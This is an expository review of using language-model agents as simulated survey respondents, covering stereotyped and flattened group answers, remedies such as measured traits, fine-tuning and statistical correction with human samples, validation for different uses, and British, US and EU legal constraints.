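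The results for race changed between versions of *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. The first version reported that interviews cut the accuracy gap between racial groups from 3.3 to 2.1 points. In the current version, interviews alone widened the gap by 1.8 points, and no other persona changed it significantly. The current version uses a different model and different questions, so the benefit for race evidently does not hold in general.

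Equal accuracy across groups does not guarantee a correct group difference. Suppose the agents are right about 90% of women and 90% of men, but every error among women turns a rejection into an acceptance, and every error among men turns an acceptance into a rejection. The simulated acceptance rate is then 10 points too high for women and 10 points too low for men, so the difference between them is off by 20 points.

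The correlation between political ideology and other attitudes had an average strength of 0.57 among demographic agents, 0.38 among agents with interviews and survey answers, and 0.26 among people. Adding interviews and survey answers thus removed more than half of the excess correlation relative to people. It did not improve predictions in economic games. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.27 with demographics, 0.29 with interviews and survey answers, and 0.28 when the average choice was predicted for everyone.

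Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026), in *Item-Mean Surrogates*, explain why even detailed personas can miss how individuals differ. They split each answer into the average answer to the question and the person's deviation from that average. In four datasets, the models' predictions explained only 2% to 11% of the variation in these deviations. In all four, predicting the average answer for everyone was more accurate than using the language model.

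In one dataset, the explained share rose from 0.1% with an empty persona to 2.2% with demographics and 4.4% with a full record of earlier survey answers. When people answered the same questions again about four weeks later, 61% of the variation in their deviations was stable, so random noise is not the main reason for the low figures. Most of this stable part was specific to individual questions. For example, someone may trust banks but not newspapers, and such combinations are hard to predict from a general description of a person.

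Accuracy alone can mislead researchers when they judge a correction for group differences. A simulation that gives everyone the average answer scores well on accuracy, but it makes all groups identical, which removes any real differences along with the stereotype.

### Measured traits in place of stereotypes

In economic games, researchers can give agents preferences that other experiments have measured in real people. In *Bias-Adjusted LLM Agents for Human-Like Decision-Making via Behavioral Economics*, Kitadai, Fukasawa and Nishino (2025) built 1,000 agents from an American dataset with 21 such traits, including altruism, patience and dislike of inequality. Each agent had one real person's trait scores, age, gender, country and result on a reasoning test.

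This method could correct a group difference without referring to a stereotype. If women in the data are slightly more altruistic on average, but many men are more altruistic than many women, the agents start with the same small gap and large overlap. The model should then be less likely to infer altruism from the word "woman".

The agents played the ultimatum game with 100 coins. Without personas, GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted nearly every offer above 20. When the personas included all 21 traits, the distance between simulated and human responses fell by 69% for GPT-4o, 58% for Claude and 24% for Gemini. With only six traits, the distance for Gemini fell by 64%. Kitadai and colleagues suspect that Gemini takes a long list of traits too literally and rejects too many offers.

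Proposers improved less, by 13% to 23% with the full list. A responder only has to judge an offer, and traits such as dislike of inequality directly affect that judgment. A proposer also has to anticipate what the other player will accept.

The experiment did not include agents given only an age and a gender, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from the measured traits. The people who played the benchmark games were not those whose traits were used in the personas. Kitadai and colleagues also did not compare women with men.

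The model could also count a group difference twice. A woman's altruism score already reflects any real difference between women and men, and the word "woman" may add a stereotype to it. To check, the researcher can change only the gender and keep all 21 scores. If the answers shift by more than they differ between real women and men with equal scores, a simple solution is to leave gender out of the persona.

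### Training on human answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so in principle it can weaken a learned association instead of working around it. Some subgroup results are encouraging. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (2025) trained models on how different groups had answered surveys. The models' answers then matched human answers better, including for groups not in the training data. The pattern of disagreement between groups had looked completely different from the human one before training, but came to resemble it afterward. *AlignSurvey* (2025) reports that its fine-tuned models narrowed the accuracy gaps for people over 75, rural residents and people with low incomes.

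The information used in training matters as much as the training itself. Park and colleagues fine-tuned an open model, Qwen3.5-27B, on other participants' answers to the survey questions. It reached 75.2% accuracy when it was also given each person's interview and survey answers, but only 62.2% when given demographics instead. In the economic games, the fine-tuned models gave nearly everyone the same answer.

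Fine-tuning can also correct one error while making others worse. In one of Ahn and colleagues' datasets, it widened the spread of GPT-4.1's answers from 63% of the human spread to 93%, nearly eliminating the flattening. But the average answer to each question moved further from the human average, with the typical error rising from 8.6 to 20.3 points on a 100-point scale. The model also became worse at predicting how a particular person would differ from others on a particular question.

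The gains may not carry over to new questions either. Another model in the study had learned from 170 social science experiments. It explained 7.6% of individual deviations in those experiments, but only 0.7% in 40 others, where GPT-4o-mini explained 1.8% without any such training. A gender gap that fine-tuning has corrected in one set of games may therefore be wrong again in the next. (Zhao and colleagues' inkblot experiment leaves open whether fine-tuning would remove differences that a model invents.)

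Less evidence supports adjusting the model's internal state. A researcher could shrink the steering vector that shifts the model from "male" to "female". If the full vector produces a gap of 20 points and the real gap is 5, about a quarter of its strength might be right. But on a question where the model's gap was already correct, the same setting would cut the gap to about a quarter of its correct size. The researcher would need human data to choose the strength for each question, and the change would not add variety within either group. *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* mentions steering vectors but leaves them out of its comparison of remedies.

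### Combining simulated answers with a human sample

Statistical correction leaves the agents as they are and repairs the estimate. It needs a small sample of real people and a simulated counterpart for each of them. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, describe the usual method, *prediction-powered inference*. The estimate is the average of many simulated answers plus the average error on the matched cases:

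$$\hat\theta=\bar{f}_N+(\bar{y}-\bar{f}_n)$$

Here $\bar{f}_N$ is the average simulated answer for $N$ profiles without human answers. For the $n$ real people, $\bar{y}$ is the average of their own answers, and $\bar{f}_n$ is the average of their simulated counterparts' answers. If the model's answers are too high on average, the term in brackets is negative and lowers the estimate.

Suppose a researcher simulates 10,000 women and 10,000 men responding to a $3 offer, and also recruits 200 real women and 200 real men. The table shows invented acceptance rates in per cent.

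| | Women | Men | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All simulated people | 80 | 60 | 20 |
| Real people | 69 | 67 | 2 |
| Their simulated counterparts | 78 | 61 | 17 |
| Average error (human minus simulated) | −9 | +6 | |
| Estimate with a correction for each group | 71 | 66 | 5 |
| Estimate with one correction for everyone | 78.5 | 58.5 | 20 |

The model overestimates women's acceptance and underestimates men's. Across all 400 people, these errors nearly cancel out, leaving an average error of −1.5 points. Subtracting 1.5 points from both groups fixes the population average but leaves the gap between them at 20 points. Applying the same correction to both groups cannot change the difference between them.

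A single correction for everyone can make estimates for some groups worse. *Valid Survey Simulations* estimated how many calories Americans eat per day, using a fine-tuned model and one correction based on 100 real people. The error fell in six of seven subgroups, including men (from 13.9% to 8.7%), but rose for women (from 4.6% to 7.3%). Models are also often less accurate for some groups than for others. *Fairness in LLM-Generated Surveys* (2025) found that accuracy was 5 to 10 percentage points lower for women than for men among young, middle-aged and older adults.

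Correcting each group separately fixes any stable error in the group averages, whether it comes from a stereotype, from tuning or from a preference for answers labelled A, so the researcher does not have to know the cause. But the correction needs enough real people from each group, and they have to be representative of it. Wei and Zhu warn that corrections become unstable in very small subgroups, so a study of Black women over 70 needs a reasonable number of real respondents from that group.

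The simulation contributes less to the result than the formula may suggest. The corrected figure for women can also be written as $69+(80-78)=71$, where the 69 comes from the real women. The simulation adds only two points, because the model predicts that women with the profiles in this sample are slightly less likely to accept than average.

This adjustment helps only if the simulated answers predict which individuals are more likely to accept. If $y$ is a real person's answer and $f$ is the simulated one, the variance of the estimate is about $\operatorname{Var}(y-f)/n$ when $N$ is large, compared with $\operatorname{Var}(y)/n$ for the human sample alone. Suppose the correlation between real and simulated answers is 0.27, about what Suchecki and Florès found for individuals in the European survey. The standard error of the gap is then 5.6 points with the correction and 4.7 points without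 it, so adding 20,000 simulated people makes the estimate less precise.

A weight $\lambda$ on the simulated part solves this problem:

$$\hat\theta_\lambda=\bar{y}+\lambda\,(\bar{f}_N-\bar{f}_n)$$

At $\lambda=1$ this is the original formula, and at $\lambda=0$ it leaves out the simulation. The best $\lambda$ is approximately the correlation times the ratio of the human to the simulated standard deviation, or about 0.3 here. The estimates then become 69.6% for women and 66.7% for men. The gap is 2.9 points with a standard error of 4.5, which is as precise as using a human sample about 8% larger.

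Published gains are this size or smaller. With 100 real answers per question, *Valid Survey Simulations* found that uncorrected estimates were off by 35% to 86% on average, depending on how the researchers had produced the simulated answers. The weighted correction reduced this to between 3% and 5%, but it improved precision by only 1% to 7% on average, and without the weight precision got worse. Wei and Zhu tested 83 questions from two American surveys and found that ordinary statistical predictions improved estimates of averages as much as adding 7% to 12% more respondents would. Predictions from language models helped as much as adding less than 3%. The gains were usually smaller for differences by sex, age or race that were adjusted for the other attributes.

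Language models are more useful when a question is new, because ordinary prediction methods need many real answers to learn from. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a statistical model trained on 1,000 respondents.

When human answers are limited, most of them should go into the correction. With 1,000 answers, *Valid Survey Simulations* reports the smallest error when 20% are used for fine-tuning and 80% for correction. The two sets must not overlap, because a model looks too accurate on answers it has already learned. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) covers how to divide a human sample among several questions before a survey starts.

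The main limitation is that the correction adjusts the average but leaves the agents unchanged. Ms. Huang still accepts offers too often. In a simulated society, her choice affects what Mr. Wagner offers next, so the error spreads before anyone calculates an average. Studying such interactions therefore requires improving the agents.

### Fair agents and faithful agents

All these remedies use human behaviour as the standard, but people sometimes behave unfairly, so an accurate agent may be an unfair one.

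Fairness and accuracy often require the same correction, because an exaggerated stereotype is both unfair and wrong. If the simulated gap between two groups is 20 points and the real gap is 5, removing 15 points makes the agents more accurate and less stereotyped. The two goals conflict only over whether to remove the remaining 5 points.

The argument for keeping group differences is that a simulation is meant to show what people do. If simulated employers are fairer than real ones, as Wang and colleagues' tuned models were towards Black applicants, a government may drop a law against discrimination, which would harm the people the law was meant to protect. Making every group answer alike can also hide real differences, such as the greater loneliness of young adults in the European survey, and send help to the wrong people.

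One reason to remove group differences is that simulated answers influence decisions. Suppose real women accept lower salary offers than men because employers have penalised women who bargain. An accurate simulation would reproduce this, and a company that set its salaries by testing offers on simulated women would pay women less, helping to preserve the unfairness that produced the data. Fröhling and colleagues also warn of essentialism, which reduces people to a few demographic categories. Making an agent cautious only because the prompt calls her a woman does this, even if women are slightly more cautious on average.

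The salary example suggests separating the estimate from the decision. The company can use faithful agents to learn what women would accept and still pay women and men equally. This works as long as the same people control both steps. Once someone publishes a set of agents, others may use them to choose customers or screen applicants, and may not see a warning about their intended use.

The argument for faithful agents also depends on human data. Without it, a researcher who keeps a gender gap because it seems realistic may be preserving a stereotype. Setting the gap to zero is also an assumption, but it avoids inventing a difference between groups.

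## Deciding whether simulated agents can represent a population

Companies already sell simulated respondents. The advertising group Ogilvy offers "synthetic audiences" that clients can question at any time. *Synthetic data in market research*, by the survey-data company Dynata, lists a shortage of respondents first among the problems that synthetic data solves. ESOMAR (2024), the trade association for market research, published an example from the British retailer Marks & Spencer. Few buyers of the retailer's sushi were willing to take part in a survey, so it planned to give the same survey to real buyers and to a synthetic sample. If the two sets of answers agreed, it could use the synthetic sample for confidential work on new products.

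Falling response rates are also making real surveys more expensive. One provider charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people, according to QOSHE's *AI is replacing humans in responding to some surveys* (2026).

Some pollsters avoid the method. Courtney Kennedy, a vice president at Pew Research Center, said in May 2026 that Pew does not use AI to simulate public opinion, as *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026) reports. Pew has experimented with simulated respondents, but only for its own learning. Pew adds that AI has more trouble representing Republican views than Democratic ones.

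The term "synthetic data" can mislead buyers. *Synthetic Data Terminology in Official Statistics* (Turner, Stoel and de Wolf, 2026) traces it to a 1993 method for releasing survey records to the public more safely. The term now covers much else, so a client who buys synthetic data may get either altered records of real people or answers that no real person gave.

### What members of a group say, and what others say about them

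In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) asked whether simulated members of a group sound like real members or like an outsider's idea of them. They recruited 3,200 people and covered 16 American identities: three racial groups, three genders, four combinations of race and gender, three generations, and three groups defined by disability status. Some participants answered as themselves, and others answered for a group they did not belong to. The researchers then prompted four models, including GPT-4, to "speak from the perspective of" each identity and collected 100 answers per question.

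The questions covered what life is like for the group, what the person thinks about political topics such as immigration, and whether certain messages are offensive. All answers were free text. Wang and colleagues used six measures of similarity for each of the four models, which gave 24 comparisons per question for each identity.

When asked what life is like, simulated white people gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' version in 23 of 24 comparisons, people with impaired vision in 18, and non-binary people in 16. On the two political questions, the same was true in 32 of 48 comparisons for non-binary people, 27 each for people with impaired vision and Generation Z, and 26 for women, but only 15 for white people. The effect did not appear when the task was to judge messages, where identity made little difference to anyone's answers.

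The finding therefore applies to some groups and some questions. The six measures also overlap, so 23 out of 24 is weaker evidence than it looks. But the groups the finding applies to fit the explanation Wang and colleagues propose. People writing on the internet rarely say which groups they belong to, and text that names a group is often written by someone outside it. For example, white Americans seldom mention their own race, and sighted people write a great deal about blindness. When GPT-4 gave an opinion on immigration as a visually impaired person, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border".

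The models' answers also varied less than people's for nearly every group on nearly every measure. In 100 answers, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to cover only three of five possible positions. Part of this difference may arise because people rated their own answers on that scale while GPT-3.5 rated the models' answers, but there was also less variety by measures taken directly from the text. For example, simulated non-binary people kept describing how others ignore their pronouns, while one real participant called the matter "a bit complicated" and used both "he" and "they".

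Wang and colleagues tried three remedies:

- *Names instead of labels.* With names such as Darnell Pierre, most models' answers for Black men and women moved closer to what members of the group say, though not all the way. Names helped less for white people, and they cannot signal impaired vision.
- *A higher temperature.* At 1.4, GPT-4 began to produce nonsense, and its answers were still less varied than people's on every measure except the number of unusual words.
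- *Personas without demographics.* If the aim is only to collect many different reactions, details such as hobbies and pets produced at least as much variety as race or gender in most models.

These models date from 2023. More recent work confirms that flattening persists. For example, the Democrats and Republicans simulated by GPT-6.1-Sol are too uniform. Whether current models still sound like outsiders is an open question. Wang and colleagues expect the problem to last as long as models learn mainly by predicting online text, and they make no claim about other kinds of training.

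Simulated answers can still do harm when their average is correct. Suppose real and simulated blind people both rate the difficulty of their lives at 3.8 out of 5 on average, but the real respondents complain about websites they can't use and the simulated ones about never seeing a sunset. A city that used the simulated answers to decide what to fix would spend its money badly.

People who think those affected by a decision should have a say in it will also object to simulation, because even a perfect prediction of what someone would have said does not give that person a say. Wang and colleagues give the example of autism, where relatives and carers have pushed for medical treatment while autistic people have asked for accommodations and less stigma. Pew similarly holds that the point of polling is to ask real people. How much this matters depends on the decision. Disabled people lose their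 say if a ministry consults simulated disabled people about benefits instead of them, but nobody does when a company tests toothpaste on simulated customers.

### The case for simulation

Anthis and colleagues accept that current simulations have serious faults, including stereotypes and a lack of variety, but consider them fixable. Their main evidence is a study of 70 preregistered experiments with representative American samples. After adjustment for measurement error, GPT-4 predicted 91% of the variation in the experiments' average effects. They also argue that most researchers have tried only a few of the available ways to improve accuracy, such as interviews and fine-tuning.

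They do not want developers to remove every stereotype. About 90% of the chief executives of the largest American companies are men, so a simulation with equal numbers of male and female executives would be less accurate. But about 60% of American pharmacists are women, so a simulation full of male pharmacists would wrongly follow an outdated stereotype.

For now, Anthis and colleagues defend using simulated people only in pilot and exploratory studies, where finding interesting possibilities can matter more than avoiding false positives. Wang and colleagues allow much the same uses, along with cases where studying real people would distress them or cost too much. The two teams disagree less about current uses than about whether better methods can ever make simulated members of a group sound like real ones.

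The best results for simulation, including the 91% figure, come from predicting average effects, so they provide little evidence about whether a model can reproduce differences between groups. An average effect is the change that a treatment, such as a new message, produces across all participants, and a model can predict it without capturing how women and men differ. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports on a separate attempt to replicate psychology and management experiments with language models, in which the success rate for main effects fell from 77% to 42% on socially sensitive topics such as race and gender.

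### Exploratory and confirmatory research

Hullman and colleagues say that the evidence a simulation needs depends on the kind of claim it is used to support. In exploratory research, researchers look for ideas to test, while in confirmatory research they try to establish, with a known risk of error, that a hypothesis is true of people.

Many researchers show that a model matches people in one study and then use it without human participants in a similar one. Hullman and colleagues call this *heuristic validation* and consider it unsuitable for confirmatory work. It would be safe only if the study materials were absent from the model's training text, which is hard to verify without access to that text, and if the model's errors were unrelated to anything the researcher analyses.

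The second condition is the harder one to meet in studies of age, gender and ethnicity, because errors that differ between groups distort the estimated difference between them. The distortion can be large even when the model is usually right. In one demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, labels from a language model were 90% accurate, but an estimate based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% interval contained the true value only about 40% of the time. Researchers can rule out such errors only with human answers, and if they had enough of those, they would have little need for the simulation. For confirmatory research, Hullman and colleagues therefore recommend statistical calibration, which combines simulated answers with a human sample.

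Simulated agents can mislead researchers even in exploratory work. In the replication study, which covered 156 experiments, the models reproduced up to 81% of the significant main effects, but they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none. If a researcher screened 100 hypotheses, ten of them true, at those two rates, about eight true hypotheses and 75 false ones would pass. Only about 10% of the hypotheses that passed would be true, the same share as before the screening. Some models did better, and an effect that is not significant in people may still exist. Ranking hypotheses by the size of the simulated effect may also work better than testing for significance. But a researcher who screens hypotheses with simulated agents should check on past experiments that doing so improves the odds of finding true ones.

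### Finding where a simulation goes wrong

Survey researchers have long used a scheme called *total survey error* to list what can make an estimate wrong. It separates errors of representation (the survey missed some of the people) from errors of measurement (the answers do not capture what the researcher meant to ask). Sen and colleagues (2026) adapted the scheme to language models in *Total simulated survey error*. According to *Answering the persona, not the person*, their version assigns each error to a stage in the design of the simulation. In a test on the 2024 American election, the choice of persona details made the strongest and most consistent difference of any stage, in particular whether the details included attitudes such as party and ideology.

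A simulated population can be unrepresentative before any agent answers a question, especially if the model invents the people in it. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five older models 826 completed personality questionnaires and asked for a person to fit each one. GPT-4o made 99% of these people white, 0.05% Black and 85% agnostic. When the researchers changed the questionnaires to give the highest possible score for psychoticism, a trait linked to hostility and lack of empathy, the share of LGBTQ+ people rose from 30% to 94%, though there was no such jump with GPT-3.5. The rise looks like a learned association between sexual minorities and an unpleasant personality, although the trait also includes unconventional behaviour.

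*Responsible AI Integration in Survey Research* (Rothschild, Marlar and colleagues, 2026), written as guidance for the American Association for Public Opinion Research, proposes four criteria for a model: whether it does the intended task, how well it does it, whether the results hold up when the prompt or model changes, and whether they stay the same on repetition. It warns against assuming that success in one use carries over to another. It also recommends that every study disclose what the AI did, how many human respondents took part, and how people checked the results. The number of human respondents is the most useful of these to a reader, because the "1,000 respondents" in a report may all be simulated.

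In 2025 Esomar published *5 topics of discussion to help buyers of augmented synthetic data*, a guide for companies that commission research using synthetic data. A white paper from the industry publisher Greenbook recommends synthetic data for generating hypotheses, refining ideas and screening material before consumer tests. It advises against using the data for pricing, emotional responses or high-stakes decisions. Buyers who care about group differences should also ask the supplier for each group's results on questions that were new to its model, alongside real people's answers.

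### Four uses and the evidence they need

In *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, the choice of test also depends on the intended use. The table lists four common uses from least to most demanding.

| Use | What has to be right | Human data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Piloting a questionnaire | The problems that agents run into | The real survey that follows |
| Ranking broad segments | The order of the groups | Answers from each group to several similar questions |
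| Estimating a minority's views | The group's average and its variety | A new sample of the group |
| Replacing participants | Averages, variety, relationships between answers and margins of error | Nearly as much as an ordinary study |

When a researcher pilots a questionnaire on simulated agents, they may have trouble with an ambiguous question or an answer scale with a gap. Biased averages do little damage here because the researcher judges each problem herself. But agents that know facts as obscure as the melting point of aluminium will not misunderstand questions that a tired respondent would. In the European data that Suchecki and Florès used, real people said "don't know" or otherwise gave no usable answer 2,366 times out of 210,000. In the set-up they tested, Gemini and GPT-5-mini together failed to give a usable answer 19 times. A pilot that finds no problems is therefore weak evidence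 that the questionnaire is ready.

Simulated agents can produce good rankings of products. In a project by the consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive, language models reproduced how people ranked personal-care products by likelihood of purchase. The data came from 57 surveys with 9,300 human responses. According to Suchecki and Florès, the models reached about 90% of the reliability that people show when they answer twice.

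Segments of the population are harder to rank, and in Chen and colleagues' test Sonnet put the wrong segment on top at least half of the time. Suchecki and Florès still consider comparisons of broad segments a suitable use. (Florès founded a company that offers synthetic samples.) However, they also measured how strongly each model expressed the differences that a persona's details predict in real people, with 1 as the correct strength. Gemini scored 2.0 on trust in other people and 0.28 on interest in politics. If the same held for two segments, an equal simulated gap on both questions would mean that the real gap was about seven times as wide on interest in politics. A company could perhaps trust the order of the segments on each question, but not a claim that they differ more on one question than on another.

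Replacing participants with simulated people requires every part of the simulation to be right. *Valid Inference with Synthetic Data via Task Exchangeability* (2026) tested this kind of replacement with GPT-3.5's answers to 33 questions from a 2020 American election survey, in which people rated their feelings on a scale from 0 to 100. Intervals calculated from the simulated answers alone contained the real average for only one of the 33 questions. Adding simulated people makes this worse, because the interval shrinks while the bias stays the same. A newer model may have a smaller bias, but the interval would still not account for it.

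An accurate total does not show that simulated agents represent a population either. In *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, also written for Verasight, Morris and Leff (2026) recall that synthetic samples came within four percentage points of real results on familiar political questions, but only because many errors in subgroups offset one another. Models also miss how people's answers to different questions fit together. Suchecki and Florès describe a test by Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), who looked for the simulated person most similar to each real respondent across a whole questionnaire. All six language models left some respondents without a close match. They covered real people less well than a program that drew each answer separately from the human results, ignoring any links between answers.

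### Why small groups are the hardest to check

Simulation looks most attractive for estimating a minority's views, because few members of the group answer surveys. For the same reason, evidence that the simulation is accurate is hardest to get for this use.

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) shows how few members of a small group a large survey reaches. The survey had 5,119 respondents and a margin of error of 1.6 percentage points. A group that makes up 1% of the population would contribute about 51 respondents, with a margin of about 14 points before any adjustment for weighting. A simulation of that group could be wrong by 10 points and still fall within the survey's margin of error. Reducing the margin to 5 points would require about 380 members of the group, and a random survey would have to question 38,000 people to find them. At the price quoted earlier, that is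 equivalent to 38 surveys costing tens of thousands of dollars each.

People who respond to a survey may differ from those who don't. Pew's overall response rate was 3% after losses at each stage of recruitment. Weighting can correct for known differences such as age or education, but researchers have less information to base the weights on when a group is small and its make-up isn't well known.

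Surveys also leave some people out by design. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025), which was partly funded by a consulting firm, compared simulated Chileans with 1,482 people from a respected national survey. The simulated answers best matched those of people aged 45 to 59. The survey excludes places that are hard to reach, including Easter Island, the home of the Rapa Nui people, so even a close match cannot show whether a model represents Easter Islanders. A model trained or corrected on such a survey has the same gap, because synthetic data lacks whatever the original data lacks (UK Statistics Authority, *Data Quality and Bias*).

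The shortage affects the model as well as the test. Wang and colleagues mention the 37% of the world's population who have never used the internet, and cultures that pass on knowledge by speech. Little of what these people think is in the training text, so the model has to rely more on what others have written about them.

A model that simulates larger groups well may still simulate a small one badly. Shor and colleagues' old model was much worse at identifying the majority views of Black Republicans than those of white Republicans. To find more members of a small group, a researcher can pool several years of surveys, if opinions have not shifted much. Or she can recruit through community organisations, which is cheaper than a random search but reaches people who are better connected than most. With a few hundred real answers from either source, she could report them directly and use the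 simulation to plan the questions.

### When a decision based on a simulation meets the law

When someone acts on a simulation, the legal question is how the decision treats real people. An accurate simulation is no general defence.

Under Britain's Equality Act, *direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic. A gym that charges women more because simulated women seemed willing to pay more is treating them less favourably because of their sex, which the Act allows only under specific exceptions. The rules for age are looser, and a business may treat age groups differently if doing so is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim.

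The same test applies to *indirect discrimination*, in which a rule is the same for everyone but puts one group at a particular disadvantage. A bank might close its branches after simulated 75-year-old customers said they were happy to use an app. If real older customers could not use it, the bank would have to justify the closures, and answers from agents that are better informed than real customers would be weak evidence.

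In the United States, Title VII also covers neutral practices with unequal effects. If an employer's hiring test excludes far more women than men, the employer must show that the test is job-related and consistent with business necessity. Title VII and the federal age law apply to employment, so neither would stop the gym, although state law might.

Under section 149 of the Equality Act, public authorities in Britain must also have due regard to the need to eliminate discrimination and advance equality of opportunity when they make decisions. A ministry that asked only simulated disabled people about a change in benefits might struggle to show that it had met this duty.

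The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about an identified or identifiable person, so it doesn't apply to an invented Ms. Huang but probably does apply to an agent that runs on the transcript of a real woman's interview. Deleting the woman's name may not be enough to avoid the regulation if her age, job and village still identify her. The regulation gives extra protection to data on ethnic origin, health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation, but not to age or gender. A company that builds agents from its customers' records therefore needs a stronger legal basis to include their ethnicity than their age.

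The regulation also restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. If a lender's software rejected a 70-year-old applicant because simulated 70-year-olds had handled money badly, the rule could cover her even though she was not one of the people simulated. If the regulation permits the decision on the basis of a contract or her consent, she can demand that a person review it.
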